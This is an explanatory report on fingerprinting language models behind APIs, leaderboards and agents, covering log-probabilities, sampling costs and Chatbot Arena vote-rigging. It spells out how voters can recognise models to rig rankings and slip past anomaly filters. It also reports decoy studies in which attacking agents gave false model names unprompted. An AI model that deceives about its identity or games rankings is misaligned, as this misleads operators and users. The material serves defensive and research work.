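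Support for log-probabilities has since become less consistent. The reference page for OpenAI's *Create chat completion* says that the available settings differ between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. On the company's forum, a developer reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* getting log-probabilities from those models with reasoning switched off, but an empty list when also asking for output in a fixed data format. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another reports getting 20 values from GPT-5.4 but having trouble with GPT-5.4-mini.

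Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). According to a later thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, the platform had begun rejecting log-probability requests for previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, which it had previously accepted. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt could still get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, and asked Google whether this was a fault or a decision. Google has also used a daily cap, which a user in *Get logprobs at output token level* reached after three calls.

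An operator that buys access to a model whose API returns log-probabilities can choose whether to pass them on to users, and one that hosts an open model decides what its own interface returns.

### The cost of sampling instead

Without log-probabilities, a counterparty can estimate a probability by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. If the true probability is $p$ and the counterparty collects $n$ independent answers, the standard error of its estimate is

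$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For the discount question, with $p=0.3$ and $n=100$, the standard error is about 0.046, so the buyer typically gets an estimate between 0.25 and 0.35. Halving the error takes 400 answers, and reducing it to 0.001 takes 210,000. Withholding log-probabilities therefore forces the buyer to estimate by repeated sampling what it could otherwise read exactly, which is harder still if the operator also limits repeated queries. The buyer only has to sample the seller's model, since it can compute exact probabilities on its own copy of an open candidate.

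A buyer can tell models apart by combining rough estimates of many probabilities, so the cost of estimating one precisely is not a strong protection. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) did this with ten simple tasks, such as naming a random number from 1 to 100, a favourite colour or the result of a coin flip. Each task was put in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which made 40 questions. Most models were asked each question 30 times at the usual temperature, and the expensive ones 15 times. The study covered 165 models and collected 326,047 responses for $34.44.

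Each model tends to repeat certain answers. When asked for a number up to 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 returned 47 most often, and GPT-4o alternated between 42, 37 and 57. On a typical question, a model gave its most common answer 71% of the time. Bruckner compared models by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of answers and 1 for sets with nothing in common. On a single question, the median divergence was 0.075 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.489 between different models.

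A model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Bruckner also tested whether the method could confirm a claimed identity. With all 40 questions, the equal error rate, at which the test wrongly rejects true claims as often as it wrongly accepts false ones, was 7.3%. With eight questions and about 120 queries in total, it was 10.6%.

These figures are less useful to a counterparty that has no claim about the model's identity to check. If it tested a service against all 165 models, the right model and about 12 wrong ones would pass, so the test would narrow the search without identifying the model.

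Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, does name it. He asked 94 models, including recent releases such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, for one-word answers to requests like "Name a poet" and "Name a sound". Each model's profile records how often it gave each answer in a handful of attempts. To identify a new set of answers, the method gives every candidate a total with one term per answer $i$:

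$$\sum_i \ln\frac{k_i+0.1}{K_i+0.1\,D_i}.$$

$K_i$ is the number of recorded attempts the candidate made at that question, and $k_i$ is how many of them gave the same answer. $D_i$ is the number of different answers to the question across all models, plus one. The candidate with the highest total is selected. The 0.1 prevents a single unfamiliar answer from ruling a candidate out.

| Questions, each asked once | Exact model identified | Family identified |
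|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 39.9% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 84.9% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 100.0% |

Forty one-word answers identify the exact model more than nine times in ten, whereas guessing would be right 1.1% of the time. If all forty answers were to a single question, they would give only a rough estimate of one probability. Much of the accuracy comes from the scoring formula. On a subset of the questions, forty answers identified the model 92% of the time with this formula and 65% with Bruckner's measure of distance, which needs more answers per question.

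Hidden system prompts make identification less accurate. An early experiment in *TRAP* (2024) found that a model's "random" four-digit strings changed with the system prompt. Parikh tested 14 of his models with 31 questions, each asked twice. Accuracy was 98% without a system prompt, 89% with "You are a helpful assistant." and 86% with a line introducing the model as Ava, a friendly assistant. A seller's agent with pages of instructions would probably be harder to identify, but the counterparty could build its profiles using its own sales prompt.

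The chair seller's operator could refuse to name a poet, as with other off-topic probes, and the buyer could then switch to one-word questions about chairs. No one has tested this, but the choice of questions may not matter much, since random sets of 40 questions from Parikh's list all reached between 89% and 94%.

A counterparty that can set the temperature can also lower it to reduce the number of answers it needs to sample. Suppose two tokens are tied in one model, and a slightly different model scores one of them 0.01 higher. At temperature 1, that token's probability is 0.5025 instead of 0.5, and it takes about 40,000 answers to bring the standard error down to the size of the difference. The model divides the scores by the temperature before the softmax, so at temperature 0.01 the probability becomes 0.73, and about five answers are enough.

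Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, built a detector on this principle. They send very short prompts at temperature 0 and keep those for which the first word of the answer varies between attempts. They found such prompts on about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. Hourly checks were nearly as reliable as the log-probability method and would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. By the two papers' yearly figures, having log-probabilities used to make checks about a thousand times cheaper and now makes them about sixteen times cheaper. The detector finds changes and doesn't identify models, though the same prompts tended to produce near-ties when different vendors served the same model and hardly ever did so across different models. Operators can prevent this kind of detection by fixing the temperature themselves, as most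 chat services and agents do.

### Partial measures

Because log-probabilities have ordinary uses, some vendors restrict them instead of removing them. Google lists classification with a confidence level, autocomplete, and evaluating answers based on retrieved documents. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had moved to gpt-5-mini asks for another way to score the model's confidence. Withholding log-probabilities also takes a tool away from auditors. Chauvin and colleagues used them to monitor 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes in about four months.

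Returning only the top few log-probabilities removes the geometric signature, provided the interface has no logit bias. Customers can still make a basic confidence estimate because they see the value for the word the model produced. Autocomplete works less well because it needs the alternatives, and so does a classifier that has to compare ten possible labels. The returned values are exact, so a counterparty can still compare them with a candidate model's.

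Rounding log-probabilities offers limited protection. Rounded to one decimal place, the log-probability of "Yes" is −1.2, so the probability is between 0.287 and 0.317. By the sampling formula, the buyer would need about 2,800 text answers to estimate it as precisely. This rounding also turns every probability above about 95% into 100%, so a customer cannot distinguish an answer the model gives 96% of the time from one it gives 99.9% of the time, though confidence scores are often used to make such distinctions.

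Random noise has a similar problem. If the operator adds fresh noise to every reply, a counterparty can average it out, as Chauvin's team does with the natural fluctuations. To make one reply as uninformative as a single drawn word, the noise on a probability of 0.3 would need a standard deviation of about 0.46, which would make the number useless to customers too. Carlini and colleagues likewise expect that enough noise would stop their attack but could make the model less useful. They also propose adding small random components to the hidden state to make the model appear larger than it is. This barely affects customers but disguises only the model's size. In their example, a version of GPT-2 whose hidden state has 768 numbers appeared to have 1,024.

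An operator whose agent sends counterparties only text already withholds log-probabilities, and it can still use them internally. If it offers a programming interface, it should also check what other numbers it sends with each reply. Many interfaces report how many tokens a message contained, and models from different families divide the same text differently. Parikh found an endpoint on OpenRouter that was sold as Llama 4 Maverick but gave answers like those of Gemma 4. It billed three test messages at 20, 43 and 24 tokens, the same counts as vendors of Gemma 4, while other vendors of Maverick billed 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not explain the token counts.

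## Limiting queries and accounts: the Chatbot Arena case

Withholding log-probabilities makes a counterparty send more queries, and an operator can build on this by limiting how many queries each person may send. Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena that ranks language models by popular vote, is a well-studied example. A user enters a prompt, the site draws two models at random and shows their answers without names, and the user votes for the better one. Arena then fits a score $\xi$ for each model to all the votes, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which A beats B with probability

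$$\frac{e^{\xi_A}}{e^{\xi_A}+e^{\xi_B}}.$$

A high Arena rank brings a developer publicity and money. Anyone who can recognize a particular model's answers can vote for that model every time, so a fair ranking depends on keeping the models' identities hidden. In this case, Arena is the operator and a dishonest voter is the counterparty.

### Recognising a model by its words

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested how easily a voter could do this with 22 models from the leaderboard. They told Arena's developers about the weakness in August 2024 and then wrote the paper with them.

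When asked "Who are you?", Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave its name or its maker's 99.3% of the time, one version of GPT-4 did so 7.3% of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Flash never did. Arena discards votes on answers that name a model, but a voter might get past this filter by asking for the name in an encoded form.

The other approach was to train a classifier. The team took 200 prompts of each of eight kinds, including everyday chat in several languages, maths, coding and harmful requests, and collected 50 answers per model to each prompt. For each prompt and target model, they trained a logistic regression, a very simple classifier, on how often each word appeared in the answers. On English chat prompts, accuracy was between 92.0% and 95.8% for the seven models in the main comparison. With the most effective kinds of prompt, such as maths or Chinese, it exceeded 95% for most models. Even classifiers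 that used only the length of an answer were 63% to 78% accurate.

This task is easier than LLMmap's choice among 42 models. The classifier only decides whether an answer came from the target, and half of the test answers did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Unlike the buyer of office chairs, Arena's voters learn both models' names as soon as they vote, according to Arena's *FAQ*. An attacker can therefore check its guesses and collect labelled answers. Those answers also reflect any system prompt in use, which developers may choose under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

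### How many votes it takes

Huang and colleagues then simulated attacks on a copy of the leaderboard built from 1.67 million past votes. The attacker votes when its classifier detects the target and otherwise skips to the next pair. Each prompt the attacker sends counts as an interaction, whether or not it votes.

| Change in rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2nd to 3rd | 454 | 29,000 |
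| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| GPT-4o, 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| Llama 13B, 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |

Of the 16 one-place moves in the paper, 14 took fewer than 1,000 votes each but required between 9,000 and 60,000 interactions. Battles draw from about 129 models, so a given model appears in only about 1.6% of them.

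The simulation assumed that the classifier misses the target model 5% of the time and mistakes other models for it 5% of the time. In most of the results, votes make up only about 1.5% of interactions, so the counts seem to leave out votes cast after the classifier mistakes another model for the target. Those votes would outnumber the correct ones by about three to one. Most would go to unrelated models and have little effect on the target's rank, but they would make the attacker's accounts look unusual.

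Later attacks need fewer interactions. The Bradley–Terry model fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target model's ranking. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, used this to rig every battle, and found that hundreds of votes could improve a model's rank. This requires the attacker to identify all the models, not just the target. Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, simulated a compromise where the attacker votes for the target and against the three top-ranked models. Raising OpenAI's o3 from fifth place to second took 2,000 interactions, compared with 16,800 if the attacker voted only when it detected o3.

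Cho and Kim's simulated leaderboard had only about 140,000 battles. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues found in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) that the number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the leaderboard's size. Arena's text leaderboard now has more than 5 million votes, so the same change in rank might take around 35 times as many interactions there.

Voters can sometimes manipulate the ranking without identifying any model, even if every vote they cast is honest. Fleisig and colleagues moved the model Reka Core from 33rd to 18th place in their copy of the ranking by adding votes on prompts in Hungarian, a language in which the model does well.

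### What an attack costs

Huang and colleagues express the cost of an attack as

$$\left\lceil\frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{detector}}.$$

$N$ is the number of queries or votes, and $m$ is how many the operator allows per account. The number of accounts is $N/m$, rounded up, and each account costs $c_{\text{account}}$. Each query or vote costs $c_{\text{action}}$, and $c_{\text{detector}}$ is the one-off cost of building the classifier.

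The classifier is cheap. At the prices the team used, fifty answers of 512 tokens cost at most $0.128 from a closed model and $0.046 from an open one. Collecting them from ten closed and twenty open models therefore costs about $2.20 per prompt, or $440 for 200 prompts. Without any defenses, the attacker needs only one account and pays almost nothing for queries, so the classifier accounts for nearly the whole cost of the attack.

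Requiring users to log in raises the price of an account, especially if the login needs a phone number. Honest users usually have one already, so they pay nothing. But the team warns that people may use the site differently when they aren't anonymous.

A rate limit lowers $m$. The paper suggests basing the limit on ordinary users' behavior, such as their median number of queries. But half of honest users send more than the median, so a limit at the median would interrupt many of them.

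A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, makes each query more expensive because CAPTCHA-solving services charge per puzzle.

Rejecting repeated prompts looks like the strongest measure. The attacker can no longer reuse a prompt it has a classifier for, so every query requires a new set of training answers, which costs $2.20, or $66,000 for 30,000 interactions.

The price of $2.20 per prompt assumes a separate classifier for each prompt, which is no longer necessary. Cho and Kim trained one detector for each target model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) and tested it on prompts that the attacker had not chosen. The detector is a language model with 3 billion parameters that scores how much an answer resembles the target's. To make the training harder, they included answers from a small model that they had partly taught to imitate the target. Given one answer from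 the target and one from another model, the detector picked the right one 89–100% of the time, depending on the target and the set of prompts. Word counts did less well, at 63–89%. The task is harder in a real battle, where the target is usually absent.

A developer promoting its own model can identify it even more easily. Huang and colleagues point out that the developer can log every answer its interface produces and look up Arena's answers in the log. It could also add a hidden statistical mark to its model's text. Rejecting repeated prompts doesn't stop either method.

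### Detecting unusual voters

Arena can also look for users whose votes differ from everyone else's. Huang and colleagues propose estimating from past votes how likely an honest user is to make each choice. For a user who has made choices $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the test statistic is

$$T=-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln \Pr(x_i\mid\text{honest}),$$

which is large if the user often makes unlikely choices. Arena would simulate many honest users and flag anyone whose score is matched or exceeded by fewer than 1% of them.

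In the team's experiments, this test could catch attackers who voted at random in battles without their target. Attackers who followed the public ranking in those battles easily avoided detection, because they mostly voted as honest users do.

To catch them too, Arena could add a little random noise to the ratings it publishes and keep the true ones secret. If the noise puts a weak model above a strong one, an attacker who follows the published order will vote for the weak model, while honest users will tend to prefer the strong one. Arena can then compare how probable a user's votes are under the true ratings and under the published ones.

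More noise exposes attackers sooner but also moves models further from their true ranks. This is a serious drawback for a leaderboard, because honest visitors use it to learn which models are better. Adding noise would also fit badly with Arena's current policy of releasing its code and part of its data so that outsiders can check the ranking. Attackers might avoid detection anyway by having a language model judge the battles that don't include their target, which doesn't require the leaderboard.

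Rate limits make this kind of detection harder. Suppose honest users prefer the target half the time and the attacker always votes for it. An honest user would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of voting for the target in ten straight battles that include it, so that streak would be suspicious. But the target appears in only 1.6% of battles, so an account needs roughly 645 battles to show this pattern. If Arena allows 100 battles per account, each account will meet the target once or twice, which is too few votes to distinguish an attacker from an honest user.

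Fleisig and colleagues also suggest preventing users from viewing many battles without voting. This would hinder an attacker who skips 98% of battles, though the attacker could instead vote honestly on the ones they would have skipped.

### What Arena does today

Before the 2025 paper, Arena had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users, and was adding login and reCAPTCHA. At the time, its operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

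As of April 2026, Arena still lets visitors use some of the site without an account, but it gives higher limits to those who log in and refuses temporary email addresses. It limits both the total number of chats and the use of each model, and users cannot pay to exceed these limits. But Arena depends on users' votes, and in its FAQ it invites them to submit as many prompts and votes as they like. When Arena began testing a daily allowance of usage credits in August 2026, it exempted battles in its text and coding sections.

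Arena also filters votes after collecting them. In September 2025, it added a filter that removes votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In January 2026, it began to more consistently apply its filter for answers that leak a model's identity. Since May 2026, it has also counted votes from battles that it inserts into 10% of ordinary chats with a single model. These battles are less convenient for an attacker because the chats require a login and users can't choose when a battle appears.

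These measures do not make the answers harder to recognise. Fleisig and colleagues tried to identify the models behind answers in a released set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. For models with public weights, they calculated the probability each candidate assigned to the answer and chose the candidate with the highest, which gave a precision above 80%. For closed models, they generated one answer from each candidate and compared it with the real one character by character. Precision was still 40–50%, and an attacker who trained a classifier would probably do better.

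Image leaderboards have the same problem. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, generated 30 images per model for each of 280 leaderboard prompts. They attributed each new image to the model whose images it resembled most on average. Without any control over the prompts, they were right 91% of the time among 22 models, compared with 4.5% for guessing.

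These tests all ran offline, so they don't show how many false votes would survive Arena's filters. But they suggest that the ranking's protection now comes mainly from the number of votes an attacker needs and the risk of being caught casting them.

### Thirty thousand queries or eight

A counterparty in a negotiation needs far fewer queries than an attacker on Arena, who faces two newly drawn models for every vote. The buyer of office chairs has to identify only one model, once, which takes three to eight probes with LLMmap. The buyer can then rehearse on its own copy of that model, where the seller's limits don't apply.

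To show how much this matters, the table applies the cost formula to illustrative prices of $0.10 for an account with only an email address and $5 for one with a verified phone number. It leaves out the cost of the classifier.

| Account price and limit | 30,000 interactions | Eight probes | Three probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10, no limit | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| $0.10, 100 queries per account | $30 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
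| $5, 100 queries per account | $1,500 | $5 | $5 |
| $5, 10 queries per account | $15,000 | $5 | $5 |
| $5, 2 queries per account | $75,000 | $20 | $10 |

A limit of ten queries per phone-verified account could make the Arena campaign too expensive, but it would cost the buyer only $5. A genuine customer may pay nothing extra, since it needs an account to buy chairs anyway. Even a limit of two queries would raise the buyer's cost to only $20, and it would drive away customers who want to ask about price, delivery and returns.

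The price per query makes just as little difference. If solving a CAPTCHA costs $0.003, the campaign pays $90 more and the buyer pays about two cents more. Rejecting repeated prompts doesn't affect a buyer who sends each probe once. If the seller also rejects LLMmap's standard probes, the buyer can switch to AdaptPrint.

Limits slow down methods that need many answers. Suppose the seller accepts 20 messages per buyer per day. AdaptPrint's six messages can all be sent on the first day, and Parikh's 40 one-word questions take two days. Estimating a probability from 100 repeated answers takes five days, and estimating the shares of two models in a mixture from 250 answers takes 13. A model's maker who needs 1,000 answers to find a planted mark would wait 50 days, so a limit also hinders honest auditors.

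A limit is therefore more useful to an operator that has already made each answer less informative. For example, if the operator routes each query to a randomly chosen model, a counterparty under a daily query limit can need weeks to work out the mixture.

### Using several accounts or another service

A counterparty can also split its probes across several accounts. LLMmap's eight questions don't depend on one another, so eight accounts can send one each. AdaptPrint would need three accounts, one for each opening question and its follow-up. To the seller, these accounts would look like a few prospective customers who asked something sensible and didn't buy. This works as long as every account reaches the same model.

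The buyer may need to send the sales agent very few queries. If the wholesaler's website has a help chatbot that uses the same base model, the buyer can identify the model there, perhaps without logging in. One or two ordinary messages to the sales agent would then be a useful check that it runs on the same model. To prevent this, the wholesaler could use different models for the two services or apply one query limit across both.

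Counterparties can also share what they learn. If one buyer identifies the seller's model and tells the others, they don't have to send any probes until the seller changes models.

### Linking accounts that work together

To enforce a limit on someone with many accounts, an operator has to recognise that the accounts belong together. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company says it did this. It attributes three campaigns of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, to the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic says the labs conducted over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

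Anthropic linked the accounts through their IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The accounts Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Repeated prompts were another sign. Anthropic describes variations of a request to act as an expert data analyst, which would be unremarkable on its own, arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

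Even so, banning accounts did not end the problem, because the labs bought access through resellers, and a new account replaced each one Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. The resellers also spread their traffic over Anthropic's own interface and several cloud platforms. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on education, security-research and start-up accounts, which the resellers had exploited most, and it shares technical indicators with other labs and cloud providers.

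The accounts in these campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges each, so eight probes would be about 1% of an average account's exchanges. A shared payment card or IP address could still link a buyer's accounts, but eight ordinary questions about chairs would give the seller no reason to compare them.

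## Agents that negotiate and act

A query limit restricts how many probes a counterparty can send, but an agent that negotiates has to keep replying, and one that browses or writes code has to keep acting. The counterparty can collect evidence of which model is running from this ordinary work without sending probes, and some of that evidence isn't text.

### Recognising a model in conversation

*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* used a small Qwen model to hold about 240,000 conversations with agents made by pairing six base models with 40 system prompts. Most of the 70 topics were customer service or persuasion, and a few were negotiations, such as haggling with a flea-market vendor. The Qwen model kept to the topic and asked none of the conspicuous questions that LLMmap relies on.

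A classifier given only the agent's side of each conversation, about five replies on average, identified the base model correctly 98% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. It used counts of words and short character strings, along with simple measures of style such as sentence length. It could also distinguish two sizes of the same model, mistaking 5% of GPT-OSS-20B's conversations for those of GPT-OSS-120B.

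A buyer shouldn't expect 98% against a real seller. The pool included only six models, and the paper gives no separate figure for negotiations. The team also cross-validated over the whole collection, which has about a thousand conversations for each combination of model and prompt. The training data therefore probably included every system prompt, whereas a seller's prompt would be new to the classifier.

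The paper also covers the different task of deciding whether two conversations come from the same agent, meaning the same base model with the same system prompt. This method needs no training examples from that agent. In the main test, all the non-matching pairs shared a base model and differed only in their system prompt, so a good score doesn't mean that the method can identify the model. AUC is the probability that a matching pair gets a higher score than a non-matching one, and guessing gives 0.5. The method's AUC was 0.77 for a single pair of conversations and 0.94 with 50 conversations per agent.

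The team tested paraphrasing only on this same-agent task, with GPT-4.1-nano as the only target. GPT-4o-mini rewrote every reply, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. The AUC for a single pair fell by 0.10, from roughly 0.9 on this smaller test set, but combining ten pairs gave an AUC of 0.94. The paper suggests that the method relies more on content than on style. It doesn't mention retraining on paraphrased replies, which might have recovered more of the loss.

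The team did not test whether paraphrasing would stop the other classifier from identifying the base model. The closest evidence is the result described earlier, that retrained classifiers kept most of their accuracy on rewritten single answers.

After the buyer of office chairs has identified the seller's model, it can use the same-agent test to check whether the seller has changed the agent. It compares this month's conversation with last month's instead of probing again. The test also works on real services. The team tried it on five airlines' chatbots, after replacing company names and flight details and removing the opening message. The AUC was 0.87 for a single pair of conversations and 0.93 for 50.

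### Decoys that identify an attacking agent

When an AI agent attacks a company, the company sees only the requests and commands that reach its servers, not a conversation. Here the attacker is the operator, who wants to hide which model the agent uses, and the company is the counterparty. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that collect evidence about the model during the attack.

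One decoy appears to hold access keys for electrical substations. An agent has to name its model to connect, in a field that looks like a normal part of the protocol. It then has to write several short documents to get the keys, such as a log entry, a risk assessment and a rollback note. The team uses the declared name if it is plausible, and otherwise compares the writing with samples from known models.

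Some steps in an attack are more informative than others. The paper measures how well a step $g$ separates agents by

$$\delta(g)=\mathbb{E}_{c\neq c'}\big[d_{TV}\big(g(A_c),\,g(A_{c'})\big)\big],$$

where $g(A_c)$ is the distribution of what an agent with configuration $c$, its model and harness, enters at that step. The average runs over pairs of different configurations. If all agents enter the same thing, $\delta$ is 0. If no two agents ever enter the same thing, it is 1, and a single visit is enough to tell any two apart. Opening a web page has a low $\delta$ because the agent has little to choose, while writing a risk assessment has a higher one.

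The true value of $\delta$ is unknown, so the team improved its decoys by trial and error. Several agents attacked each version, a language model tried to sort the resulting records by attacker, and a second language model revised the decoy.

With 15 candidate models, the name the agent declared was enough to identify its model in 84–90% of attacks, depending on the decoy. The agent's writing alone identified the model in 36–54% of attacks, compared with 6.7% for random guessing. On the two decoys that collected both, combining them identified the model in 90–92% of attacks. In 32% of attacks, the agent gave at least one false name without being told to. Most of these names were placeholders or retired models, so the team used the first name that was neither.

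The weaker results for writing may be partly due to a shortage of examples. Each model attacked each decoy only about 18 times, while the conversation study had around 40,000 transcripts per model.

The team then instructed six models to give a false name. Accuracy in identifying them by declared name fell from 95% to 8%, but accuracy from their writing fell only from 81% to 77%. The writing classifier did better here than in the main test, probably because this test covered only six of the models and one type of attack, which was already among the reference samples. Even so, telling a model to lie about its name removes the easiest evidence but leaves its writing nearly as recognisable as before.

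### Browsing and coding

A website can identify a visiting agent without asking it to write anything, as Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) found in *Known By Their Actions*. They gave 14 models the same browsing harness and had them look up facts on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon. A script in the page recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and the time between them.

A classifier trained on these records achieved an average F1 score of 73–79%, depending on the set of tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing. F1 combines the share of a model's sessions that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model. The score rose as the classifier saw more of a session, from 27% after ten recorded events to 56% after 50 and 72% after 100.

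The length and variability of the agent's pauses were the strongest evidence of which model was running. Adding random delays between actions therefore sharply lowered the original classifier's score, but a classifier retrained on delayed sessions recovered most of the loss by relying more on where the agent clicked and which keys it pressed. Telling the agents to follow a fixed browsing procedure also worked only until the classifier was retrained. In a test on shopping tasks, the procedure cut the original classifier's score from 92% to 44%, but retraining raised the score to 96%.

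Changing the harness hid the model better. In a test with six models and two harnesses, a classifier trained on one harness scored 10–21% on the other, close to the 17% expected from guessing. Training on both restored the score to 74–81%. Unlike an operator that uses a popular harness, one that builds its own and keeps it private therefore gets some protection, because the counterparty can't run the candidate models in it to collect training sessions.

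A private harness does much less to disguise writing. When Pasquini and colleagues left one harness out of the training data, their writing classifier's accuracy fell by only three or four percentage points. In 92% of attacks, they could also identify which of four harnesses the agent was using, based on side effects such as how long it waited for a stalled request.

The way a coding agent works reveals which model it uses. The method in *Who Is Behind the Harness?* gives an agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions. The first tests whether the agent checks its own repair. The second includes a test run that fails once for a temporary reason, and the third includes an outdated test that contradicts the instructions. The method records which files the agent inspects, when it runs tests and how it reacts to errors. In one example, DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and replied,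 Kimi K2.7 reread the file after editing it, and MiniMax M3 looked up related code and ran the tests.

The method's first guess among 24 models was right 91–99% of the time on three harnesses, each with its own set of reference runs. In a test with six models, altering the agents' final messages didn't change the method's accuracy. The same change reduced the accuracy of MET, which compares texts, from 83% on one harness and 50% on another to 17% on both, about the rate expected from random guessing.

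This mild alteration added a notice, removed model names and tidied the spacing. It left intact the agent's intermediate messages, which the method uses. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work without the original final message, but not that it can work without any text. The counterparty also ran the harness on its own computer and saw every command, whereas the chair buyer sees only what the seller's agent sends.

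### Offers that a rewriter can't change

A rewriting filter can turn "I could go down to $180" into "We can offer $180", but it can't change the price without changing the deal. It also can't change when the agent lowers its price or which offers it accepts. If models bargain differently, these decisions could help someone identify which model is answering.

The limit on faithful rewriting therefore also applies to the terms of a deal. Even if a rewriter removes every difference in wording, an observer can still tell two models apart at least as well as their offers alone allow.

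Suppose the seller's agent runs on either model A or model B, and the buyer considers them equally likely. The list price is $200 and the buyer always opens at $140. Model A counters with $190 in 70% of negotiations and $180 in the other 30%, while model B counters with $190 in 30% and $180 in 70%. The total variation distance between their first counter-offers is 0.4, so after one negotiation the buyer's best guess is right with probability $(1+0.4)/2=0.7$.

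The buyer can improve on this by repeating the opening in separate negotiations and guessing A if $190 is the more common answer. After 15 negotiations, it is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=8}^{15}\binom{15}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{15-k}\approx 0.95.$$

The number required depends heavily on how different the models are:

| Share of $190 answers, A and B | Distance | Right after 1 | Right after 5 | Negotiations for 95% |
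|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.2 | 60% | 68% | about 65 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.4 | 70% | 84% | 15 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.8 | 90% | 99% | 3 |

These figures are invented, but real models can differ by more than any of them. The Granite versions that played Chicken in opposite ways in Mammadli and colleagues' experiment are at a distance of 0.96, so an observer who saw a single round would correctly identify which version had played it 98% of the time.

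Each negotiation gives the buyer several observations, because it contains several counter-offers. If every round were as informative as the first and independent of the others, three negotiations of five rounds would provide the 15 observations. The rounds are unlikely to be independent, since an agent that starts high will tend to stay high. But the buyer also learns from later rounds how fast the agent lowers its price, which the first offer alone doesn't show. If A lowers its price by $2 a round and B by $6, the buyer will notice the difference within two or three rounds.

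Offers are much less useful for picking one model out of 42. If an agent only answers $190 or $180, the buyer learns just one number from its first counter-offers, the share that are $190, and many of the 42 models will have similar shares. The buyer would do better to narrow the list using the text first, then use the offers to choose among the two or three models that remain. Limits on accounts also help the seller, because a buyer who opens 15 negotiations without ordering a chair is easy to notice.

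The hidden system prompt complicates the comparison further. If the seller has told its agent never to go below $185 in the first round, both models will answer $190 more often than they did in the buyer's rehearsals. The more precisely the operator's instructions determine the offers, the less the choice of model affects them. Not knowing which model it faces then matters less to the buyer too, because it can practise against either one if both make the same offers under the same instructions.

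An operator can go further and let an ordinary program set the prices, so that the model only writes the messages around them. The offers then reveal nothing about the model, and a buyer who rehearses against a copy of it learns nothing about how the seller sets prices. Per-query routing also affects decisions because it varies which model makes each offer, but an agent that holds firm in one message and gives way in the next may bargain badly.

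### Messages that carry only offers

The other option is to remove the text. Both sides could exchange messages in a fixed format, with fields for the price, quantity and delivery date, and a choice to accept, refuse or make a counter-offer. The chair seller's agent might then send only 40 chairs, $180 and 12 March.

A fixed message format removes everything that the text classifiers use, including vocabulary, layout, refusals and invented names. The buyer can't ask the agent to name a poet or choose between two espresso machines, and AdaptPrint has no answer to continue. The format also blocks attacks that depend on text, such as the string that LLMmap planted in a web page, if the agent receives nothing else from the buyer. As long as the messages reveal nothing beyond the terms, the format automatically reduces the distance between two models to the distance between their terms, which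 is the best a rewriter can do.

A message format can unintentionally reveal which model is answering. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) identified models from the structured messages that agents send to software tools. They told an agent to copy an awkward string of characters exactly into one field. Models divide such strings into tokens differently, and some make mistakes that cause the tool to reject the message. The agent sees the error and tries again, and the method records each attempted repair.

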